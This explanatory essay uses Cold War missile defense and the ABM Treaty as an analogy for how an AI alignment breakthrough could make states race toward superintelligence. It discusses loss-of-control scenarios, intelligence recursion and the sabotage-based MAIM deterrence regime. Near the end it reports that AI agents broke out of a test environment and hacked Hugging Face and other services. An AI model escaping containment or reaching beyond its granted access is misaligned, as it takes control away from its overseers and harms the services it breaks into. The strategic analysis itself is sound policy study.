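# Missile defense and the ABM Treaty as an analogy for escaping mutual AI vulnerability

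## Missile defense, mutual vulnerability and the comparison with AI

Missile defense is the attempt to destroy ballistic missiles, or the warheads they release, before they reach their targets. During the Cold War, many American strategists came to believe that defending a whole country this way could make nuclear war more likely, or at least start an arms race in which both sides spent heavily and ended up no safer. They thought the United States and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other because each expected devastating retaliation, and that a side that trusted its defenses would fear retaliation less.

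A similar worry arises about artificial intelligence (AI). A government or company building a very powerful AI system has at least one selfish reason to go slowly, since it might lose control of the system. If it came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it had solved this problem, it would have less reason to go slowly, and its rivals might realize this. How closely this resembles the missile case depends on the details of both, and strategists have debated those of missile defense for some sixty years.

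### Why a shield can be dangerous

The basic terms appear in "Mutual Deterrence," a 1967 speech by US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. A *first strike* is an attack that destroys the enemy's ability to shoot back, not just any attack that comes first. A *second strike* is retaliation with the forces that survive an attack. *Assured destruction* is the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still do the attacker unacceptable damage, which for McNamara meant that the attacker's society would no longer be viable. When both sides have this ability, the condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The term describes that condition and does not imply that American officers aimed their missiles mainly at cities; McNamara used his damage figures to help decide how large a force to buy. MAD is the best-known case of *mutual vulnerability*, in which each side can suffer grave harm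 whatever it does first, so neither gains by acting.

Strategists distinguish two kinds of stability in such a standoff, and a shield can undermine either. *Crisis stability* means that neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis, and *arms-race stability* means that neither has a reason to build more weapons because the other has done so.

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and A builds a shield that can stop 150. If B launches all its warheads, 850 get through, and the shield makes little difference to the damage. But if A strikes first and destroys 800 of B's warheads on the ground, B has only 200 left to launch, and the shield cuts the number that arrive to 50. The shield is therefore far more useful to A if A strikes first. A may have no plan to do so, but B can do the same calculation, and in a crisis it has to consider launching its warheads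 before A can destroy them. The shield gives both sides a new reason to attack first.

A shield can start an arms race even without a crisis. Before A had its shield, B could count on 200 warheads arriving after A's most damaging first strike. With 150 interceptors in place, B needs 350 surviving warheads for 200 to arrive. If A can still destroy four in five on the ground, B needs a force of 1,750. In this illustration, A's 150 interceptors lead B to build 750 new warheads, leaving A facing a much larger arsenal than the one that made it want a shield.

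### McNamara's argument of September 1967

McNamara spoke to 500 editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, according to TIME's *The Missing Card*, published that month. He had opposed missile defense for years, but pressure to build a system had grown, for reasons he had set out in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. The Soviet Union was deploying hardened missiles faster than American intelligence had forecast and had started an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow. China had launched a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles. The American system, Nike-X, had advanced enough that production might be feasible, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a decision to deploy it.

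His argument starts from the premise that the United States must assume the worst about an aggressor's capabilities and intentions, and that the aggressor must believe the United States is both able and willing to retaliate. By his count, the country had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. Delivering 400 of these on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry, so the alert forces alone carried more than five times that number.

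McNamara believed that the Soviet Union did not want a first-strike capability of its own, but he added that the question was in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep its assured destruction capability whatever Soviet leaders intended. Soviet planners presumably also prepare for what their rival could do, whatever its intentions. If so, they will respond to an American shield however peaceful the reasons for building it.

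*U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (1967), by Bernard Gwertzman of the Washington *Star*, quotes at length McNamara's argument about the shield itself. McNamara said every feasible system worked by firing missiles at incoming warheads, so an enemy could defeat it by sending more warheads, or dummy warheads, than the defender had missiles to deal with. He said a heavy shield would cost about $40 billion and would not significantly improve security, though money was not his main objection. The archive summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) gives his reason for waiting as the "action-reaction phenomenon": the Soviets would have a strong motive to increase their offensive forces until they had cancelled the American advantage. The United States would then have to respond, and the cycle would continue, to no sensible purpose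 on either side.

According to casualty estimates printed in TIME, a Soviet surprise attack would kill at least 120 million Americans if the country had only a thin missile defense. Advocates of a thick defense around the fifty largest cities claimed it would cut the toll to 30 million. McNamara replied that the Soviets would build more warheads and bring the toll back to 120 million, so the thick defense would save those 90 million lives only if the Soviets did not respond.

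After making this argument, McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defense. George Wilson's *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved* (1967), in the *Washington Post*, described a system meant primarily for a Chinese attack. The decision was mostly consistent with McNamara's argument, which was against a heavy shield facing an equal who could respond. China had no large arsenal with which to overwhelm the defense, at least for a while. Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that China might have 10 to 50 rudimentary intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s, enough to kill between 5 and 10 million Americans, and that the thin system could cut the losses to less than a million. People who cite McNamara for the view that all defenses are destabilizing overstate his case.

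McNamara did warn of pressure to expand the thin system into a heavy one aimed at the Soviet Union, and Senator William Fulbright predicted that it would soon be thick. *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial written the day after the speech, called the decision itself a fair example of the "mad momentum" that McNamara had deplored. He had produced no new evidence about China since January, when he told senators that the decision could wait, and political pressure for an American system had risen in the meantime.

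Much of the argument depends on an assumption about cost. TIME's *The ABM*, a later article, pointed out that McNamara's reasoning requires the attacker to be able to offset any improvement in defenses cheaply and easily, and that some experts rejected this assumption. Strategists express the point as a *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what the attacker pays to get one more warhead through divided by what the defender pays to offset it. If the ratio is well below one, the attacker will keep up and the defense is futile. An attacker facing a ratio above one is in a losing race and might respond in some other way or not at all.

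The argument also failed to persuade Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, when McNamara tried it on him over lunch at the June 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused, and Gwertzman reported his answer that Russia saw nothing provocative in building an ABM system. But five years later his government signed a treaty limiting such systems. Still, a defense can look harmless to the people who build it, and an American theory about what alarms Moscow was not evidence that Moscow was alarmed.

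In hearings in January 1967, TIME reported, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that a thick shield would keep Soviet leaders from concluding that the United States could not survive a Soviet first strike, or that it would never strike first itself. Wheeler counted both uncertainties as advantages. A Soviet planner would have recognized the second as the crisis instability described above, since a country that fears a first strike has a motive to strike early. McNamara objected to the heavy shield chiefly on arms-race grounds, so Wheeler's argument for the shield supports the crisis instability objection better than McNamara's case against it does.

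### Reagan's concession

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which kept each side's missile defenses very small. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed at a shield against the whole Soviet missile force. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, under George W. Bush, to build a limited defense against smaller arsenals. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered work on a far more ambitious national shield, which he later renamed Golden Dome. It would also have to defend against Russian and Chinese missiles.

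In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, and proposed to counter the Soviet missile threat with defensive measures. He admitted that defenses raise problems: "If paired with offensive systems, they can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". He said no one wanted that, and in the next sentence called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

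But Reagan's own program paired defenses with offensive forces. He expected the work to take years, probably decades, and promised to preserve the nuclear deterrent throughout. In the same speech he reported that the country was building the B-1 bomber and one Trident missile submarine a year. Throughout the transition, the United States would have had a growing shield and a modern offensive force, the same combination A had in the illustration. He also complained that the Soviets now had enough accurate weapons to destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground. If Moscow had announced a national shield on top of those weapons, Washington would almost certainly not have seen it as humanitarian. Reagan said the United States sought neither superiority nor political advantage, but by McNamara's reasoning such assurances count for little, because the other side plans for what its rival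 is able to do.

### Alignment, loss of control and MAIM

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. It should prevent *loss of control*, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fullest attempt to treat these as matters of deterrence is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

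*Superintelligence Strategy* describes several ways people could lose control of AI, including a slow slide into dependence on automated systems and the deliberate release of an unsafe one. The one that bears most on rivalry between states is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper argues that people would probably lose control of such a process if it ran at full speed with today's safeguards. A state might try anyway, because the same process could give it a *strategic monopoly*, enough power to upset the nuclear balance and impose its will on rivals.

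Hendrycks and colleagues derive from this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, a deterrence regime in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could begin with spies and with hackers who quietly degrade a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the building and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. They argue that MAIM partly describes the situation today, since datacenters are easy to attack and hard to protect, and a state that makes such a bid must already expect sabotage. They also propose that states keep the threat credible and contained, for example by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, opening projects to inspection and building datacenters far from cities. MAIM has critics, and whether it would work depends largely on whether a rival could find and disable a project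 in time.

In their argument, states have grounds to sabotage a rival's AI project whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. Loss of control would put everyone's survival at risk, and a powerful AI under the rival's control would put other states' survival at risk. A convincing alignment method makes the first outcome less likely and the second more likely. That may be a great improvement for the world at large, but other governments would be trading a danger they share with the rival for one the rival does not share.

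### The comparison as a mapping

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the ABM Treaty for a different analogy, in which the counterpart to a missile shield is a datacenter fortified against an enemy's attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that missile defenses threatened to upset the balance between the superpowers, who responded by preserving their vulnerability to each other. They argue that states should likewise reach formal understandings not to fortify their datacenters against sabotage. They also consider large-scale fortification unwise and barely practical. Building underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary datacenter and push the total cost into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and rumors of it alone could alarm a rival.

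The alignment comparison keeps the structure and changes what fills it.

| Role in the argument | Missile defense | Hendrycks and colleagues' analogy | Alignment comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes its owner feel safe | Missile shield | Hardened datacenter | Alignment method |
| The harm it should prevent | Retaliation | Sabotage by rivals | Loss of control |
| What the owner might then dare to do | First strike | Bid for AI dominance | Bid for AI dominance |

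The last column is an inference that neither the nuclear strategists nor Hendrycks and colleagues make. It has some support, because Hendrycks and colleagues write that, without coordination, whether states start a recursion depends on their probability of losing control. If so, a state that comes to think this probability is tiny has one less reason to wait, much as a state that trusts its missile shield has one less reason to fear retaliation. The event that matters is then a *perceived alignment breakthrough*, in which a state or laboratory comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it can keep very powerful AI under control.

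Other passages in the same work count against the comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind, and they recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a threshold of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If leaders' tolerance for risk is closer to the double-digit figure than to Compton's, fear of losing control does not restrain them much, and a breakthrough would remove little restraint.

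They also compare controlling a recursion to steering a large institution that can drift from its purpose and needs constant correction as new problems appear, rather than to a puzzle that somebody could solve once. On that view, a laboratory that announced a solution would probably be wrong. The comparison with missile defense still holds, because a government that wrongly trusts its shield may take the same risks as one whose shield works. The difference is in who gets hurt, since a false belief in alignment could lead to the loss of control that the method was supposed to rule out.

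Beyond the analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help a state invent, among other weapons, an anti-missile system good enough to eliminate an adversary's ability to strike back. A state that trusted its alignment method enough to build superintelligence might hope to get this missile shield too, and a rival would have to consider both the superintelligence and the shield.

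### What a judge of the claim has to ask

Whether an alignment breakthrough would be destabilizing in this way depends on the answers to the questions below. Their order matters because a clear "no" to the second would leave much less to settle in the others.

1. What is restraining the state now: fear of what a rival would do to it, or fear of what its own system would do?
2. Does fear of losing control in fact restrain anybody who is building powerful AI?
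3. Can the state or laboratory test the breakthrough before relying on it?
4. If its confidence is only partial, what does that much confidence permit it to do?
5. Does the method pass the tests that Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, set for missile defenses in 1985, namely that they work, that they survive attack and that adding to them costs less than defeating them?
6. Do the techniques that keep a system under control also make it more powerful?
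7. What does a rival gain and lose from the breakthrough, and how much of it can the rival see?
8. Going by the record of missile defense, how will the rival respond?
9. Which remedy fits the danger: limiting the method, sharing it or disclosing it?

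## Identify the restraint: fear of retaliation or fear of one's own system

Fear of an enemy's retaliation, which a missile shield guards against, can restrain a government. So can fear of losing control of its own AI system, which would be just as dangerous if the government had no enemies. A government can lose either fear while keeping the other.

Anyone who makes a claim about an alignment breakthrough therefore has to specify which fear it would remove. The breakthrough can free a state from restraint only if the state was holding back because it feared its own AI. An alignment method doesn't protect a state that is holding back because rivals threaten to sabotage its datacenters, as in MAIM, since a missile can destroy a well-aligned system as easily as a badly aligned one.

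### Self-deterrence

Strategists call restraint of this kind *self-deterrence*. Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, traces the term to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when it usually meant NATO's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, for example on West German soil to stop a Soviet invasion. Some writers also used it for fear of Soviet retaliation, but Michaels considers this a misuse because such fear is ordinary deterrence.

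Scholars disagree about what else to include. Robert Jervis used the term for fear of dangers that exist mainly in the mind, such as Britain's fear in the 1930s, when it greatly exaggerated what the German air force could do to it. Richard Ned Lebow focused on a policy's domestic political, moral and psychological drawbacks. T. V. Paul's definition is the narrowest: "self-imposed reputational concerns arising from moral, legal, and other normative considerations". It doesn't cover a government's worry that its AI will escape, because that worry isn't about reputation.

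Michaels also finds Paul's definition too narrow. Michaels defines self-deterrence as any restraint that comes from fear of consequences the adversary has not threatened. This covers a state's fear of its own AI system, but it also covers President Kennedy's fear in October 1962 that an American attack on Cuba would lead the Soviets to seize West Berlin. Moscow had not threatened to do so, but Kennedy was still afraid of an enemy's reply. The comparison with AI needs a stricter definition, in which a state fears what its own action or weapon would do to it even if no enemy replied.

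Even with a clear definition, it can be hard to tell which fear is restraining a state. Germany did not use poison gas against Poland in 1939 or Norway in 1940, although neither was likely to retaliate with gas. Michaels offers three explanations: gas had no military advantage, Hitler and his generals had bad memories of it from the First World War, or they feared alienating world opinion and starting a gas war with Britain or someone else. Some eighty years later, he can say only that the last is at least as plausible as the others.

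Rivals can also take credit for restraint that they didn't cause. In the 1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could overcome Iranian resistance in six to fourteen weeks, but would then probably need 300,000 to 500,000 men to occupy the country. According to Michaels, American officials knew of these difficulties but still discussed a possible invasion almost entirely in terms of whether the United States could deter it. A government could make the same mistake about a rival that is developing AI slowly. It might credit its own threats of sabotage when the rival was afraid of losing control of its own system, and be unprepared when that fear went away.

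### Nuclear winter

The closest nuclear case of self-deterrence is nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to cause a severe drop in temperature. The idea came from a 1983 study called TTAPS, after Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Carl Sagan, who wrote it. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that less than half the explosive power in the American and Soviet arsenals would be enough to cause it.

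In a Harvard lecture quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Really Cold War*, Sagan said that the attacked nation "need not lift a finger" for retribution to reach the aggressor. In 2012 Toon and another climate scientist, Alan Robock, called this "self-assured destruction".

A missile shield can't protect a country from nuclear winter, because it stops warheads but not smoke. Carl Sagan introduced the public to nuclear winter in a *Parade* article in October 1983, seven months after Reagan proposed his shield. The article reached more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. If Sagan was right, a country with a perfect shield could destroy every enemy missile on the ground and still ruin its own harvests.

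How much this would restrain a planner depends on how large an attack must be to cause a nuclear winter. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes Sagan's proposal to cut the world's arsenals below 1,000 weapons, a threshold under which he thought nuclear winter very unlikely. An attack with one warhead for each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos that McNamara counted in 1967 would reach that threshold. But silos stand in open country, and attacks on them would probably produce much less smoke than attacks on cities, so a disarming strike might have been the kind of large attack least likely to cause a winter. According to a summary of *Nuclear Winter Implications for U.S. and Soviet Nuclear Strategy*, the TTAPS results suggested that the effects of a 100-megaton war might be nearly as severe as those of a 5,000-megaton war. On that estimate, even a small attack on cities could be suicidal.

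Critics disputed the science almost immediately. Sagan (1983) had written that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims, and critics thought TTAPS fell short of them. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* cites a March 1986 US General Accounting Office report on the uncertainties and "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", a *Foreign Affairs* article in which the atmospheric scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the cooling would be much milder. Robock, Toon and others have since defended the idea with newer climate models. The disagreement continues, largely because nobody knows how much of a city would burn or how high the smoke would rise.

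If nuclear winter is real, it was a danger for many years before 1983, but it restrained nobody because nobody had calculated it. Afterwards, a leader who had come to fear it from reading Sagan could lose that fear by reading Thompson and Schneider's "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", even though the arsenals had not changed. In this respect, that paper, rather than Reagan's shield, may be the nearest nuclear counterpart to an alignment breakthrough.

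But the reappraisal can't have made a first strike much more tempting, because the attacker would still have faced thousands of surviving warheads. Losing self-deterrence is most dangerous when little else restrains a state. In the AI case, the other restraint would be sabotage, and critics doubt that sabotage would work.

Self-deterrence can also make a government's threats less credible. The Harvard Crimson pointed out that nuclear winter made it hard for the United States to promise a nuclear response to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, because carrying out the promise would be suicide. Similarly, a government that fears its own AI can't convincingly threaten to answer a rival's superintelligence project with its own. An alignment breakthrough would make that threat more credible, which might discourage the rival or just alarm it.

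### The first-strike threshold

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts a nuclear standoff and an AI race into the same few lines of algebra. In the nuclear case, a state considering a first strike has a chance *p* of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. A successful strike is worth *V* to it, retaliation costs it *D*, and acting costs it *I* whatever happens. Waiting preserves the status quo, which Tan counts as zero. The strike is worthwhile if *p* times *V* is greater than *I* plus (1 − *p*) times *D*, so the smallest prize that would justify it is

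V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. When the strike has a 10 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth 910, over nine times the damage from retaliation. At 50 percent it must be worth 102, and at 90 percent only about 12.

A missile shield lowers this threshold in two ways. It can raise *p*, if a strike counts as successful when the shield can stop whatever the enemy has left. It can also lower *D*. In the earlier example, A's shield cut the warheads arriving from 200 to 50. If the damage fell in proportion, *D* would fall from 100 to 25, and the threshold at even odds would fall from 102 to 27. B can raise *D* again by building more warheads.

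Nuclear winter would harm the attacker even if the strike succeeded. If that harm is also 100, a strike that is certain to succeed still needs a prize of 101. Shields and more accurate missiles can't reduce this figure, which falls only if the attacker comes to believe that the winter would be mild.

### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan then turns to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Here *p* is the chance that the system is aligned when a state deploys it, and *D* is the harm from a catastrophe if it isn't. In the strict winner-takes-all version, the first state to deploy gets *V* if its system is aligned, and the second gets nothing. If the system is misaligned, both states suffer *D*, because the catastrophe is global.

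Deploying first therefore yields *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and coming second yields −(1 − *p*)*D*. The ruin term, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever the prize, *V*, exceeds *I*/*p*, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A state that only asked whether deployment was worth the risk would need a larger prize, (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*, which is the same expression as the nuclear threshold. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. With *I* at 1, *D* at 100 and even odds of alignment, the region runs from 2 to 102, and raising *D* to 1,000 extends it to 1,002. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the region without discouraging any state from deploying. A shorter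 version of the argument, written for the Lowy Institute, describes mutually assured destruction as "merely a baseline condition".

The effect of an alignment breakthrough depends on which test the state applies. The figures below again use *I* = 1 and *D* = 100.

| Chance that the system is aligned | Smallest prize that justifies deploying if the rival will hold back | Smallest prize if the rival is certain to deploy |
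|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 10 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the rival will hold back, a breakthrough that raises the chance of alignment from 50 to 99 percent cuts the threshold from 102 to 2, which is the effect the comparison with missile defense predicts. If the rival is certain to deploy, the same breakthrough cuts it only from 2 to 1, because fear of a catastrophe was already not affecting the decision. Tan's result is alarming, but it counts against the comparison. In the race he describes, a breakthrough both sides shared would remove very little restraint and would make a race that would happen anyway much less deadly.

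### Would the rival deploy anyway?

Much of the contrast Tan draws between the AI race and the nuclear case comes from how he treats the rival. In the AI race, the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred", so waiting does nothing to avert the catastrophe. His nuclear formula instead assumes that a state that waits is safe. This leaves out crisis instability, the danger that a nuclear power certain its enemy is about to launch may strike first because it would not be safe waiting either.

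Doubt about whether the rival will deploy restores much of the restraint. Suppose that if the state waits, the rival will deploy with probability *q*, at the same risk. A share *q* of the ruin term then cancels, so the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. With even odds of alignment, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if it is 90 percent likely to, and 52 if it is 50 percent likely to. A 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back makes the threshold six times higher. Tan accepts something close to this when he discusses monitoring. He writes that a leader that knows its rival can't deploy for a long time can go back to asking whether deployment is worth the risk.

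The model also leaves out the benefit of both states waiting. Tan assumes that more time spent on safety research raises the chance of alignment, with diminishing returns, so two states that waited would each have safer systems. But his thresholds compare coming first with coming second at a single moment, and he leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

The result also depends on the winner-takes-all assumption. If the state that comes second gets 40 percent of the prize, the threshold in the race is five times as high, and if it gets half, no prize is large enough to make a state deploy early. However, the equations understate the fear of defeat. Tan writes that the loser forfeits its sovereignty, yet he gives it a payoff of zero when the winner's system is aligned, the same as if nobody had deployed. A realistic payoff for defeat would be negative, which would give states more reason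 to race.

The right assumption about the rival depends partly on when the decision is made. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says they model the choice before a race begins, while he models it during one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all, though they warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing a race. So for now it seems wrong to treat a rival's deployment as certain.

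### When only one side has the breakthrough

So far we have assumed that both states have the same chance of aligning their AI. But a breakthrough in alignment may well belong to only one of them, in which case the fear of catastrophe no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to go first.

Tan shows this with his *saviour premium*. If a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, deploying first wins it the prize and also prevents a deployment it considers more dangerous. The premium is *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of alignment. With *D* at 100, a state that puts its own chance at 90 percent and its rival's at 50 percent gains a premium of 40. An advantage of one percentage point would be enough to offset what the state loses by acting, so this state would deploy first even if the prize were worthless.

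Unlike the cancellation effect, this result holds even if the rival isn't certain to deploy. With chances of 90 and 50 percent, a state that deploys for no prize loses 11 on average, 10 from its own risk of catastrophe and 1 from acting. If it waits, it loses 50 times the probability that its rival deploys. Waiting is worse if that probability is above 22 percent.

A state with an alignment method could sincerely believe that it was protecting everyone by hurrying to develop AI. The more it feared a catastrophe, the more it would hurry, even if the method didn't work. Missile shields have no similar effect, because nobody launches a first strike to make sure that it comes from the country with the better defenses. As long as the other side doesn't have the method too, this incentive to hurry is a stronger reason to worry about a breakthrough than anything in the comparison with missile defense.

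### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that well-informed states would rather not race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

A superintelligence that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. It would give them a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and such fast growth would leave researchers less time to develop new methods of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general. They argue only that anyone who makes the case for racing must consider it more likely than they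 otherwise would.

They conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (The table fits their argument only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) With these numbers, a state should expect to do better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is more than one in nine. They therefore think that even imperfect verification of an agreement could be enough.

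If an alignment breakthrough convinced a state that it would not lose control, racing alone would look better to it. If the payoff for racing alone in the table rises from 2 to 8, the state must be more than one-third sure of the other's restraint for restraint to be the better choice. If the payoff rises to 12, no amount of trust is enough, because racing alone beats mutual restraint. The trust dilemma has then become a prisoner's dilemma.

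Another of the paper's examples shows the same shift without invented payoffs for success. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally bad whether or not China keeps control. On these figures the United States builds, but it would wait if it thought a Chinese project less than 10 percent likely. If a breakthrough cut its own risk of losing control to 1 percent, that threshold would also fall to 1 percent, and no inspector could guarantee that the chance of a Chinese project was so low.

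Katzke and Futerman could answer that loss of control is only one of the three dangers they describe. A rival might still go to war to stop the project, and even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people so much power at home that democracy might not survive. If leaders take these dangers seriously, the payoff for racing alone could stay well below 10 after a breakthrough. But the people who would hold that power may not see it as a danger, so fear of it is likely to be the weaker restraint.

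Their argument describes what informed states would prefer, which may not be what actual governments feel. It is closer to Tan's than it seems, since a state in a trust dilemma also races once it is sure that its rival will. The two differ mostly on how sure a state must be before it races, and an alignment breakthrough lowers that threshold, making a race more likely.

### What a rival can do about it

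Self-deterrence has a great advantage over retaliation and sabotage because it doesn't require anyone to make a threat. Fear of one's own system works even when no rival knows the project exists.

Fear of one's own system also depends entirely on what the state believes, and the state can change its mind without anyone's permission. A few uneventful years with capable systems might weaken the fear as much as a scientific breakthrough would. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies complacent, and they compare this to how decades without nuclear war have led people to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

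A state can respond to a rival's missile shield by building more warheads. It has no similar response to a rival that trusts its own AI alignment method, because nothing the state builds will make that method fail. It can threaten sabotage, but that replaces the rival's lost fear of its own system with an ordinary deterrent threat, which the state has to make credible.

A rival can also try to bring the old fear back. Michaels takes from the strategy historian Lawrence Freedman the idea that a deterrer can influence an opponent's fears even when it cannot cause what the opponent fears. A rival could do this by publishing evidence that the alignment method fails. The rival would gain from the doubt whether or not it was justified, so the state would have reason to distrust the evidence unless its own researchers could reproduce it.

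An accident might be more persuasive. Tan predicts that even a serious AI disaster short of human extinction would not slow the race, because it would raise estimates of *D*, and *D* cancels. That prediction holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. If there is a real chance that the rival will hold back, a higher *D* raises the threshold again, and an accident could restore some of the fear that the breakthrough removed. But if each side believes its own method is safer, a higher *D* also increases the saviour premium, and both may conclude from the accident that they have to hurry.

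## Check whether fear of losing control restrains anyone

The reactions to several non-catastrophic accidents with AI systems in the second half of 2026 give some idea of who fears losing control enough to slow down. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both paused some of their work that year. The American and Chinese governments discussed the danger, but nothing they agreed on requires either to slow down.

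An alignment breakthrough can remove the restraint imposed by fear of losing control only if that fear is restraining someone. Official statements are weak evidence that it is, because making them requires little sacrifice. Better evidence is a government or company giving up something it wants, such as a product launch or a few weeks of training, because it isn't sure it can control a system.

### What the two governments say

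Both governments say that people should stay in control of AI. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that a main purpose of the dialogue was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a concern about misuse.

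Loss of control came up more clearly in the autumn. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that at a Washington summit in late September, the two leaders agreed to hold talks in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Bessent named uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said that the work had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

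(The American name for these talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading. Trump's administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, not just for systems far better than humans.)

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* noted that the details of the incident channel had not been settled on the day of the meeting.

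A state could keep all these promises and still build a system it can't control. The military agreement is about how states use AI, and the incident channel would help only after something had gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents to them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

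Trump has also spoken against slowing down. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he urged caution about AI's few bad sides, but called it almost entirely positive and promised to oppose any global rules that would stifle it. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

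### What the governments do

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration tightened its controls on AI chips. The new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies can't use them through datacenters there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry objected and threatened countermeasures. The rule is meant to slow China and exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as one would expect from a government that worries more about a rival's AI than about its own.

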